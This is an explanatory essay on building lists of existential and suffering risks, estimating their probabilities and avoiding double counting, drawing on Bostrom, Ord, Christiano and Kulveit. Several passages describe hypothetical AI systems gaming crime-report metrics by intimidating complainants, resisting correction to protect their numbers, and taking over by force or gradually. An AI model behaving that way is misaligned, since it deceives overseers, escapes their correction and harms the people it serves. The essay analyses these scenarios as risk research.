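Bostrom's "shrieks" are futures in which a technologically enhanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He admits that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, but he thinks some would count on most reasonable views. In one, a person's mind runs on a computer and makes itself more intelligent, which helps it find further improvements, until it is far ahead of everyone else. If this person is selfish and stops others from following, the whole future reflects one person's preferences.

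Another of Bostrom's examples depends on a disputed value. Many people alive today would like to live long enough to join an enhanced civilisation. If a good future must include as many of them as possible, a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential catastrophe, since almost all of them would be dead by then. Bostrom adds in a footnote that, on this view, the 150,000 deaths a day when he was writing were part of a disaster already in progress. Someone who cares equally about people born later would hardly mind the delay, and Bostrom leaves open which view is right.

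The same thing happens with his "crunches", in which humanity never reaches the enhanced stage. In one of them, technological arrest, the necessary technology proves too difficult to develop. A reader who doesn't want humans to become anything else might see no catastrophe in a million years of ordinary, contented human life.

A compiler can deal with this by writing the value judgement next to the entry, for example "bad if a good future requires enhanced humans". Readers who disagree can then cross out that entry and keep the rest.

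The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) suggests that people may also avoid the worst futures because they are horrific to think about, and that preventing extinction is easier to care about because it protects oneself and one's family. This is a guess about motives, but it is a good reason to search for futures full of suffering separately, instead of relying on a search for disasters to find them.

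### Futures that contain vast suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk sets its threshold for an s-risk relative to the expected future suffering that people's actions could affect. So an event that creates a trillion miserable lives is an s-risk for someone who expects little suffering otherwise, but may not be one for a pessimist who expects a billion times as much. The threshold used here compares suffering with the past, so it doesn't depend on how much suffering someone expects.

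*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) uses the same three types as the Center's beginner's guide.

- **Incidental s-risks** are side effects of something people or machines do for another reason. An AI-run economy might build huge numbers of worker robots, or simulate the history of the Earth for research, without anyone checking whether the robots or the simulated creatures can suffer.
- **Agential s-risks** involve deliberate harm. In a conflict between a compassionate power and a ruthless one, the ruthless side might threaten to create suffering minds unless it gets its way, and then carry out the threat.
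- **Natural s-risks** arise without anyone's involvement. Evolution has already produced a great deal of misery among wild animals, and the same process might be under way on many other planets.

The causes matter because the remedies differ. A reliable test for suffering in machines would help with the robots, but the ruthless power would have no interest in using it, except perhaps to make its threat more convincing. Some cases are also easy to misclassify. If settlers brought wild animals to lifeless planets because they liked forests, the animals' suffering would be incidental, although it would look the same as natural suffering.

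Baumann also distinguishes s-risks by whether they are known, whether they come from action or omission, and what kind of being suffers. A compiler can use these distinctions as prompts. Asking how humans, animals and digital minds could each come to suffer by accident, by intention or through nature gives nine questions. Some of the answers will be dull, but somebody who started with asteroids and viruses would be unlikely to ask how digital minds could come to suffer by accident.

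Most of these processes could also create happiness by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this but argues that the happiness doesn't cancel out the suffering for anyone who gives even somewhat more priority to preventing suffering. Someone who weighs them equally would need a further reason to expect more suffering than happiness.

Some examples show how far s-risks and existential catastrophes coincide:

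| Future | Existential catastrophe? | S-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | No |
| A few million survivors farm peacefully and never rebuild | Yes | No |
| A permanent dictatorship fills many planets with forced labourers | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system kills everyone, then builds vast numbers of machines that suffer | Yes | Yes |
| 10³⁵ happy beings share the universe with 10²⁵ unhappy ones | No | Yes |

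The last row describes the mostly happy civilisation with a wretched minority, using numbers from the Center on Long-Term Risk. One being in ten billion is unhappy, which would be less than one person on today's Earth. In a civilisation that large, it comes to 10²⁵ unhappy beings, more than a million billion times the number of people now alive. Whether that future is good or bad overall depends on how much happiness one thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. The AI case shows that an s-risk can occur without human survivors, so a compiler who looks only at futures in which people survive will miss some s-risks.

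Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction, and a lack of positive value* that measures against one of these risks may increase another. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of disaster shelters, which make it more likely that some people survive, but the survivors might rebuild with worse values and more dangerous arms races than today's. A list that combines extinction and vast suffering in one entry would hide that trade-off.

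### Following a measure until it fails

Other surviving futures go wrong because a civilisation gets better and better at achieving something it never really wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law explain how a measure can fail. To find failures large enough for a catastrophe list, a compiler can take the measures that people already use and ask four questions about each:

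1. What are people working hard to raise or lower?
2. What is that number supposed to stand for?
3. As they get better at changing the number, what will they do once the honest methods run out?
4. Who would notice the difference, and could they correct it?

Reported crime, for example, is supposed to stand for public safety. Police departments in the United States use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the results affect officers' pay and promotion. Clarke (2020) writes in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* that CompStat made cities much safer at first, but also led officers to misreport crimes or leave them out of the records. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40 per cent. Clarke got these figures from a podcast, so they illustrate the problem but may not be accurate.

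Suppose there were originally 100 crimes, all recorded. After the change, there are 60 crimes, of which 20 are recorded. Half of the apparent improvement is real, and two thirds of the remaining crimes are missing from the records.

Now suppose the city gives the job to an AI system that tries thousands of tactics and keeps whichever ones reduce the number of reports. Some will be good, such as sending patrols where burglaries happen. But when those stop lowering the count, the system may find that longer forms discourage complaints, or, in an example from Clarke, that it can offer better protection to people who don't complain. If reports fall from 20 to 5 in a year while crimes rise from 60 to 70, the chart shows a 75 per cent improvement even though the city has become more dangerous.

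The city could catch this by asking a random sample of residents whether anyone had robbed or attacked them. The survey would work as long as nobody's pay depended on it and residents could still tell what had happened to them. If the AI system also had to produce good survey results, it would have a reason to frighten people into silence or persuade them they were safe.

False crime figures in one city are far from an existential catastrophe, so the scenario belongs on the list only if something similar happens to most of the institutions people rely on and they can't reverse it. Without the fourth question, this procedure would mostly produce a list of bad policies.

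### When every institution has the same problem

*What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), describes how people might survive and things might still go badly for all of them. The first part distinguishes two kinds of task. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many kinds of persuasion and see which works. If you want to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, you can't learn how by counting votes. Machine learning is very good at the first kind of task, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well we can pursue goals that aren't.

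In his story, companies pursue profit, which at first means serving customers and eventually means manipulating them and capturing regulators. Investors want to use their money to affect the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who make them believe they have done so. Legislators pass laws that seem to solve problems, while people gradually lose the ability to see whether the problems still exist. For a time everyone copes by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Later, fixing the measures becomes too complicated for people, so they hand that over too, to systems that pursue measures of their own.

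People do get richer for a while, so reasonable people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when they agree that something is wrong. Human values end up as one of many influences on the future.

This might happen faster than the post suggests. In the comments, Christiano called the first part misleading in one respect, because he expected the period to be short, and an AI takeover by force might follow perhaps a year or so later. A compiler would then have to list such a history under either "gradual loss of control" or "AI takeover", not both. He also said he considered it most typical for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the story describes what failure would look like rather than what he expects to happen.

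### Competition that nobody controls

In Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, the bad outcome comes from competition and doesn't require a badly chosen measure. He notes that human evolution is slow mainly because human generations are long. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly and change their own design without waiting for a rival to displace them. Some would spend part of their resources on "hobbies", his term for anything people value that isn't economically productive. The others would spend everything on growth. Bostrom adds that the most productive activities might not even involve consciousness.

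A small difference in growth rates is enough. Suppose, in an invented example, the two groups start with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grows by 9 per cent a year while the others' grows by 10 per cent. The hobbyists own about 29 per cent of everything after 100 years and about 1 per cent after 500, although they are far richer than at the start.

Bostrom says that whether this relative decline counts as a whimper depends on how much potential is lost. The scenario requires property rights to hold almost perfectly over cosmic distances. If they don't, more efficient competitors take what the hobbyists have, and the hobbyists die out.

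A tax on those without hobbies might protect those who have them. But it would have to apply everywhere, because any society that didn't pay for hobbies would eventually outcompete the ones that did. Bostrom concludes that the only protection may be a "singleton", a single independent decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. He also lists a misguided world government among his crunches and a repressive one among his shrieks, so this protection against one bad future could lead to two others. He warns that the process may be impossible to stop once it has started, so people might have to choose between these dangers before they know much about either.

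### People who are no longer needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin much closer to the present in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Shops sell coffee to consumers who have money, and most consumers have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, the total value of what the economy produces, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI systems did nearly all the work, the economy would not have to depend on people as either workers or consumers.

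GDP is a good candidate for the four questions. People use it as a measure of prosperity, and it has worked tolerably well while people have done most of the producing and buying. In an economy run by AI systems, GDP could grow rapidly because companies were building computing centres for one another, and anyone looking only at GDP would think the economy was thriving.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, much as Bostrom does. In *relative* disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, so scenarios that begin the same way can belong in different parts of a list.

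Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, the economic problem would move to the state. They point to countries funded mainly by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by AI profits would be in a similar position, and it could use AI systems for policing, so it would not need human officers who might refuse an order.

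They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruined the people who believed it used to die out with them, but this limit would disappear if AI systems could keep spreading it. People as a whole could lose influence in these ways even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. A compiler should state that condition in the entry, because a world war, an effective ban or a sudden takeover in the meantime would lead to a future that belongs under a different entry.

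### Whether people could reverse it

A slow decline is an existential catastrophe only if it becomes permanent, and Clarke found Christiano's post thin on this point. He proposed five reasons why people might fail to reverse the trend:

- Any company or government that stops using the systems first falls behind.
- Those who profit from them lobby against restrictions.
- The official figures look good, so people disagree about whether there is a problem.
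- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people no longer learn the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves resist correction, because it would make their numbers worse.

Clarke uses the first three to explain delay and the last two to explain how the delay could become permanent.

His closest precedent is New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and early trade with the British made them better off. Tribes could hardly refuse to buy guns, since those without them were devastated in the Musket Wars. But they paid for guns and tools with land. In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once they had established themselves, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

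The case shows that a whole people can lose control of its future through a series of trades, each sensible for the tribe that made it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the British were settlers with their own aims from the beginning. Clarke calls his precedents far from decisive and says that someone should look for cases where the same pressures did not lead to permanent loss.

Christiano gave a more direct reason for permanence in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they can't take it back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it.

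Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that a partial loss of control would last long. If AI systems were still fairly well behaved, people would use them to build better ones and undo the damage. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. A compiler who agrees with him should give a lower probability to a long, comfortable decline and divide the probability removed from it between recovery and takeover.

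### The objection that these futures are too vague

One objection to scenarios such as "humanity gradually loses control of its future" is that they are too vague to be given a probability. Two people might both put this one at 5 per cent, one thinking of starvation and the other of a parliament that always follows its AI adviser. Their matching estimates wouldn't show that they agree, and no future historian could tell them whether they had been right.

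Adding detail helps only up to a point. Christiano admits that any precise vision of catastrophe will be very unlikely. *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann, 2019) calls individual s-risk scenarios "highly speculative" and instead studies risk factors, the conditions that would make s-risks more likely or more severe. Like the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues describe, these conditions help people decide what to fix, but they aren't scenarios that the compiler can list.

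The Center on Long-Term Risk answers that nobody has to know which scenario will occur. There may be many ways for powerful agents without compassion to cause vast suffering, and only one of them has to happen. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will occur. If twenty independent scenarios each have a 1 per cent chance, that chance is about 18 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't justify the 1 per cent figure. If each scenario has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the total is only about 1 in 5,000. The scenarios are also unlikely to be independent, since several require the same kind of AI system.

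A better reply is to define the outcome precisely and leave the path open. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Someone compiling a list could define an entry as "by 2200, people control less than 1 per cent of the world's spending, and no government or movement is able to change this". A historian in 2200 could check the spending share from financial accounts, but would still have to judge a specific question, whether any government or movement could change it.

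The compiler can then ask for the probabilities one at a time. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI systems will do nearly all paid work by then, a 30 per cent chance that people would lose control of spending if that happened, and a 20 per cent chance that they could not then regain it. The probability of all three is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but splitting the estimate into steps lets two people who disagree find out which step they disagree about.

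Precise definitions have the same problem as crime figures. If regulators started to track how many corporate decisions AI systems made, a company could employ someone to sign whatever its system recommended. Someone would occasionally need to check that the definition still matched what it was meant to describe.

### Drawing the line between bad and acceptable

A well-defined outcome must also be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Clarke gives four possible endings to Christiano's story. Humans might slowly die out unnoticed, as insects do. They might live in addictive virtual worlds, without disease or ageing but also without freedom. They might be better off than people today but have only 1 per cent of the universe's resources that humanity could have used. Or they might correct the measures along the way and get much of what they value. Clarke thinks Christiano had the 1 per cent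 future in mind.

A future that is better than the present but far short of what was possible is hard to classify. Bostrom counts a future as a whimper if a civilisation achieves only a "minuscule degree" of what it could have, so a world better than ours could still be an existential catastrophe. A world that achieved 30 per cent of what it could have would probably not count as a whimper, which would put it in the same category as one that achieved 95 per cent.

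Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best possible future. If there is an 80 per cent chance of an okay outcome, okay outcomes score 30 on average, and all others score 0, the expected score is 24. One project would raise the chance of an okay outcome to 82 per cent, and so raise the expected score to 24.6. Another would leave the chance at 80 per cent but raise the average okay outcome from 30 to 40, and so raise the expected score to 32. Maxipok favours the first project, although the second would raise the expected score more than ten times as much.

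The result in this example depends on how much okay outcomes can be improved. If they already averaged 99, the second kind of project could add at most 0.8 points, while the first would add almost 2, so Maxipok would give the right answer. Its defenders can also argue that people who would never agree on the difference between a 30 and a 40 can agree that extinction is bad, and that survivors can improve a mediocre future later. But survivors can't improve a future that has become permanent, which is why Clarke's five reasons matter on both sides of the line.

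The line also hides differences among the catastrophes. Someone who thinks a universe full of misery is worse than an empty one would score the miserable one below zero, perhaps at −50. Maxipok treats lasting misery the same as extinction, so a project that replaced extinction with lasting misery would seem to do no harm.

Someone compiling a list can use a yes-or-no threshold to decide what counts as a catastrophe and still record how bad each one would be. Kaplan and Garrick's table already had a column for damage. For gradual disempowerment, that column would need a range, from slow extinction to a comfortable life on 1 per cent of what humanity might have had.

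## Making the list add up to a total

A list of catastrophes gives a meaningful total only if every possible future falls under exactly one entry. Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* is good to practise on because it gives both separate probabilities and a total for existential catastrophes over the next hundred years. "Anthropogenic" risks are ones people cause, and "unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. Aird (2020) records the figures in a public database of such estimates.

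| Entry | Ord's estimate | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.33 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
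| All other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

The entries sum to about 19.0 per cent, but Ord gives the total as 1 in 6, or 16.7 per cent. Explaining the difference requires knowing how the entries overlap and how Ord rounded.

Overlaps are easiest to spot when one entry is a subtotal. The last row already includes Ord's separate estimates for supervolcanoes (1 in 10,000), asteroids and comets (1 in a million) and exploding stars (1 in a billion). Adding those as well would count them twice, though the error would be only about 0.01 percentage points.

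### Three ways entries can overlap

Two entries can share a cause. *Extinction of the human species* describes AI advancing other sciences, such as bioscience, faster than people can understand or govern them. If a cult uses an AI model to design a virus that destroys civilisation, the catastrophe seems to belong under both AI and engineered pandemics. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that his pandemic entry covered laboratory research that makes diseases more dangerous, biological warfare, and terrorists or cults. The cult's virus fits that description whether or not an AI model helped design it.

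A shared cause can also link two separate disasters. Suppose the coming century is equally likely to be calm or reckless. In a calm century, AI and engineered viruses pose no danger. In a reckless one, each has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other. Each therefore has a 10 per cent chance overall. If the two risks were independent overall, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 per cent. Here it is 18 per cent, because both catastrophes can happen only in a reckless century and so coincide more often.

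Catastrophes can also form a sequence. A nuclear war might cause a collapse, and the collapse might end in extinction many years later. *Extinction of the human species* considers nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone directly but says it would severely weaken the response to other threats. For example, a world recovering from such a war might lack the resources to divert an asteroid. If the asteroid then caused extinction, one expert might count that outcome in an estimate for nuclear war, while another might count it in an estimate for asteroids.

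Finally, humanity can end only once, so one catastrophe can prevent another from being the cause. If a virus kills everyone in 2060, an asteroid that arrives in 2090 cannot end humanity. The probability listed for asteroids could therefore mean the chance that an asteroid *would* end humanity if nothing else did so first, or the chance that an asteroid actually *will* end it. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity on their own. There is a 1 per cent chance that both would do so, and if each is equally likely to come first, each has a 9.5 per cent chance of actually ending humanity. The 9.5 per cent figures add up to 19 per cent, the correct total, whereas the stand-alone figures add up to 20 per cent.

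For any two events, the general rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If two dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs can be anywhere from 10 per cent, if they always occur together, to 20 per cent, if they never do. Likewise, if Ord's entries are stand-alone probabilities, the total must lie between 10 per cent, his figure for AI alone, and 19.0 per cent, the sum of all his entries.

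A compiler can remove the overlaps by keeping the nine entries and adopting a rule that assigns each catastrophe to one of them. This is much more practical than listing every combination, such as "AI and nuclear war but nothing else". Nine entries would produce 512 combinations, including the one in which nothing happens, and nobody could estimate most of them.

### Choosing an entry for each catastrophe

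Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, points out that scenarios with different initiating events can lead to the same end state. A compiler can therefore file a catastrophe under its first cause, its last cause, or anything it could not have happened without. The third option can be called the rule of necessary contribution.

These rules can give very different answers. In one hypothetical case, a drought made worse by climate change starts a war between two great powers. A military laboratory uses an AI model to design a virus, the virus escapes, and civilisation collapses. A few thousand people survive for decades, until an ordinary disease kills them all.

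| Filing rule | Entry in Ord's table |
|---|---|
| First cause | Climate change |
| Final blow, if the list counts extinction | Naturally arising pandemics |
| Final blow, if the list counts lost potential and the survivors could never have rebuilt | Engineered pandemics |
| Necessary contribution | Climate change, engineered pandemics and naturally arising pandemics |

Filing by first cause suits people who want to stop catastrophes early, but there is always an earlier cause. The drought came partly from greenhouse gas emissions, which came from burning coal. Kaplan's method sets a stopping point. He begins with a clear description of the "as planned" scenario, in which everything goes right, and treats every other scenario as a departure from it that starts with an initiating event. If the compiler's plan for the century already includes the warming and the drought, the war is the first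 departure. But the case could not be filed under war in Ord's table, which has no entry for conventional war.

The final cause is often easier to identify, but it may be the least important. In this example, a reader would conclude that ordinary disease was the danger, although it could kill everyone only because so few people were left. Which cause is final also depends on the outcome the list counts. If the survivors could never have rebuilt, humanity's long-term potential was lost in the collapse, decades before the last person died.

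Listing a catastrophe under everything that was necessary to it gives the fullest account of what went wrong, but several things may be necessary to the same catastrophe, which would then be counted more than once. This method can also leave a catastrophe off the list. If a nuclear winter and a virus struck together, and either alone would have killed everyone, neither would have been necessary, so the catastrophe would not be listed under either.

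Suppose cases like the imagined one have a probability of 0.1 per cent and Ord's figures don't yet include them. Filing them by first cause doubles the risk listed for climate change, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. If the list counts extinction, filing them by final blow instead raises the risk listed for naturally arising pandemics elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.11 per cent. The total danger to humanity is the same either way. Under the rule of necessary contribution, the cases add 0.3 percentage points to the sum, three times their actual probability.

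A compiler can avoid some of this trouble by recording each path in full, using one rule to calculate the total, and re-sorting the paths for other purposes. A shelter designer could sort them by their final event, while a treaty negotiator might care more about how they begin.

Compilers need a rule even for which risks count as "natural." *Extinction of the human species* places naturally occurring pandemics among the threats linked to human activity, because their spread depends so much on how people interact with one another and with their environment. Ord lists them apart from his other natural risks. Two compilers could agree about every disease and still report different totals for natural risk.

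### Risks and risk factors

Ord's table has no entry for war between great powers. He treats it as a risk factor, a condition that makes existential catastrophes more likely. Aird quotes Ord's guess that about a tenth of the existential risk would disappear if you knew the great powers would not fight one another over the next hundred years. That is about 1.7 percentage points, and Ord's whole entry for nuclear war is only 0.1 per cent, so nearly all of the reduction must come from other entries, such as engineered pandemics or AI.

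Great-power war is therefore a different way of dividing the same total, so the 1.7 points must not be added to it. With invented odds of 1 in 3 for such a war, the arithmetic would be as follows:

- If there is no war, the probability of an existential catastrophe is 15 per cent.
- If there is a war, it is 20 per cent.
- Overall, it is ⅔ × 15 + ⅓ × 20, or 16.7 per cent.

In this example, ruling out the war lowers the probability from 16.7 to 15 per cent, which matches Ord's guess. The table already lists the catastrophes that follow a war.

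Ord's wording makes the guess harder to interpret. He asks how much risk would disappear if you *knew* that no such war would happen. A century without one is probably also a century in which governments cooperate and diplomacy works, so the news would lower your estimate of the risk for reasons that have little to do with the war itself. Preventing a war in a hostile world might reduce the risk by less than 1.7 points.

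Climate change appears both as an entry, at 0.1 per cent, and as a risk factor. When Ord considered a century in which climate change wasn't an issue, he guessed that existential risk would fall by between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Aird notes that this could mean a percentage of the total risk, which would be at most 0.17 percentage points. He takes it to mean percentage points, because Ord also says that climate change is a bit bigger as a risk factor than as a direct risk. Ord expects this fall because international tensions would ease and the people now working on climate change could work on something else. A list of hazards would leave out that second benefit, which has little to do with how climate change harms anyone.

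Risk factors can't be added up even among themselves. If a 2 per cent risk exists only when a war and a famine coincide, preventing either one removes all 2 points. Adding the two effects would give 4 points of risk when there were only 2. A compiler should keep risk factors in a separate table and note which entries each one affects.

### Completing the list

A partition also needs an entry for futures without an existential catastrophe, because exactly one of its possibilities must occur. Kaplan's "as planned" scenario, S₀, can be widened to cover all these futures. It would be the most likely entry in Ord's table, at about 83 per cent. Kaplan also added a small "c", for "complete", to the 1981 table of scenarios, probabilities and consequences, to show that the analyst wants all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones".

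A residual category covers the risks that the list doesn't name. Kaplan and Garrick defend adding this "other" row, though they admit it looks at first like a logical trick, because it turns the emotional question "What about the things that you have not thought of?" into the quantitative question of what probability the row should have. The row doesn't show analysts how to justify that number, but requiring them to write one down stops them from leaving unlisted risks out of the total.

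They also answered critics who refused to trust any incomplete analysis of nuclear reactors. If people don't build a reactor, they must do something else, and the analysis of that will be incomplete too, so incompleteness alone can't decide between the options. The reply is fair, but the gaps may differ in size. People have had more time to discover the surprises in a technology they have used for a century than in a new one.

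The consequences column helps show which outcomes a total covers. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of eight billion deaths gives the same product as eight million certain deaths, though the two situations are clearly different. They prefer to order the scenarios from least to most damaging and add up the probabilities, starting with the most damaging. Suppose a compiler gives unrecoverable collapse a 6 per cent chance, extinction 3 per cent and a permanent dictatorship full of suffering 1 per cent, and considers each worse than the one before. The chance of something at least as bad as collapse is then 10 per cent, at least as bad as extinction 4 per cent, and as bad as the dictatorship 1 per cent. Someone who thinks extinction is the worst outcome would order the rows differently and get different intermediate figures,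 but the total would still be 10 per cent.

### Why Ord's total is lower than the sum

The sum of 19.0 per cent is correct if each of Ord's entries means the chance that this danger actually causes the first existential catastrophe, because only one can be first. If the entries are stand-alone probabilities, and the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.8215.

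The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 17.8 per cent. If each danger were equally likely to strike in every year of the century, AI would be the first catastrophe in about 9.6 per cent of futures instead of 10, and engineered pandemics would be the first in about 3.1 per cent instead of 3.3.

Rounding can account for the rest. A probability of 17.8 per cent is about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. The simple sum is about 1 in 5.3, which would round to 1 in 5. Overlap and rounding are therefore enough to explain Ord's total, though this doesn't prove that he calculated it this way. He may also have thought that the dangers share causes, which would push the total below 17.8 per cent before rounding.

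He rounds his estimates, so he gives 1 in 6 both for all existential risk and for anthropogenic risk alone. The natural risks are too small to change the rounded figure.

The uncertainty in the entries is much larger than the gap. Ord says his estimates should show the right order of magnitude, but each could easily be a factor of three higher or lower. Changing the AI entry alone by that factor would move the sum to 12.3 per cent or 39.0 per cent.

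Survey answers are also hard to add up. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks about the chance of human extinction by 2100. Aird records median answers that include 4 per cent for "wars (including civil wars)" and 1 per cent for "nuclear wars", which are presumably part of the first group. The medians for the eight named dangers sum to 17.6 per cent, while the median for the overall risk was 19 per cent.

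Medians don't have to add up, even when every respondent's answers do, so the difference may not be the respondents' estimate for everything the survey left out. If three people judge two dangers that can't both happen, one might give them 6 and 0 per cent, another 0 and 6, and the third 1 and 1. Their totals are 6, 6 and 2 per cent, so the median total is 6. But the median for each danger is only 1, and those medians add up to 2. The same effect could explain the survey's missing 1.4 points. Counting nuclear wars twice would also raise the sum of the listed risks, which would hide part of any risk the survey did leave out.

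### What the broad entries cover

Ord's entry for "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" is the residual category, and nobody can divide it into named dangers. His entry for "other anthropogenic risks" also sounds like a catch-all, but it includes five kinds of danger that he names: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. A compiler could give each of the five its own probability. A reader who took both entries for the residual would put it at 5.3 per cent instead of 3.3, which could matter to a funder deciding how much to spend on preparing for surprises.

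The boundary of the residual entry, for unforeseen risks, is partly unclear. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, exhausted resources and lost biodiversity, but *Extinction of the human species* reports that Ord also regards environmental damage as a source of unknown threats. An environmental disaster that nobody has imagined could therefore belong to either entry. Unknown natural dangers belong in the natural row, because Ord bases it on how long humanity has survived, which reflects both known and unknown natural risks.

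The largest entry raises the hardest question about coverage. Aird asked which outcomes Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" includes, and distinguished five possibilities:

- AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with those of the people running them.
- They might try to do what those people want but make a catastrophic mistake.
- They might faithfully obey one person or group at everyone else's expense.
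- They might serve the values people believe they have, when those differ from what people truly value or ought to value.
- Systems with no goals of their own might cause harm indirectly, for example by making nuclear deterrence less stable.

Ord mainly discusses AI systems that seize control. He also mentions a gradual handover of power and the deliberate misuse of AI, but does not make clear whether his 10 per cent estimate includes them. His explanation to Wiblin and colleagues suggests that the figure refers to loss of control. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that they then fail to stay in charge of their future, which multiply to 10 per cent. *Extinction of the human species*, which uses extinction and existential risk interchangeably, describes the figure as a likelihood of extinction.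 But people could lose control of their future and still survive, as in scenarios of gradual disempowerment.

On that reading, a dictator who used obedient AI to rule forever would probably belong with the dystopias under "other anthropogenic risks", and a war that AI made more likely would belong under "nuclear war". The entries would then not overlap, provided Ord had those cases in mind when he estimated those two risks.

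Aird considered three answers. The 10 per cent might cover all five possibilities. It might cover only some of them because the others are negligible, though that would be surprising in a table that includes a natural risk as small as 1 in a billion, for exploding stars. Or it might leave out substantial possibilities that appear nowhere else in the table, in which case the sum of 19.0 per cent is too low.

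## Putting probabilities on the named scenarios

Once each entry on a list is defined, it needs a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but global catastrophes are rare and the worst have never happened, so past events alone can't supply the numbers, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. Some came from geological or astronomical records and others from one person's opinion, but they look equally reliable when listed in the same column.

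### What humanity's survival so far rules out

The best data concern natural dangers, which people have always faced. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the rate of human extinction from all natural causes combined could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has already lasted at least 200,000 years. Because they did not add up separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and other known dangers, their answer also covers natural dangers that nobody has identified.

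Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μt). If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about one in ten. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Assuming an earlier origin for humanity lowers these upper limits.

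| Starting point | Annual rate at which survival until now has a 1 in 10 chance | Annual rate at which it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, 200,000 years ago | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco, 315,000 years ago | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The lowest of these limits, 1 in 870,000 a year, is about 1 in 8,700 per century. Ord, who co-wrote the paper, puts the risk from natural causes other than pandemics at 1 in 10,000 per century, just below that limit.

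These figures are upper limits, so a compiler who enters one as the estimate will probably overstate the risk. The "1 in 10" is the chance of a record as long as ours if the rate were that high, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the rate *is* that high. To work out the second, you would need an opinion about which rates were plausible before you looked at the record.

Other evidence fits the limits. Estimates from fossils put mammal extinctions at no more than about 1.8 per million species each year, and asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once in 6 million years. One estimate has very large volcanic eruptions occurring every 17,000 years, which is still consistent with the limits because most of these would not end humanity. The worst eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa did well both before and after it.

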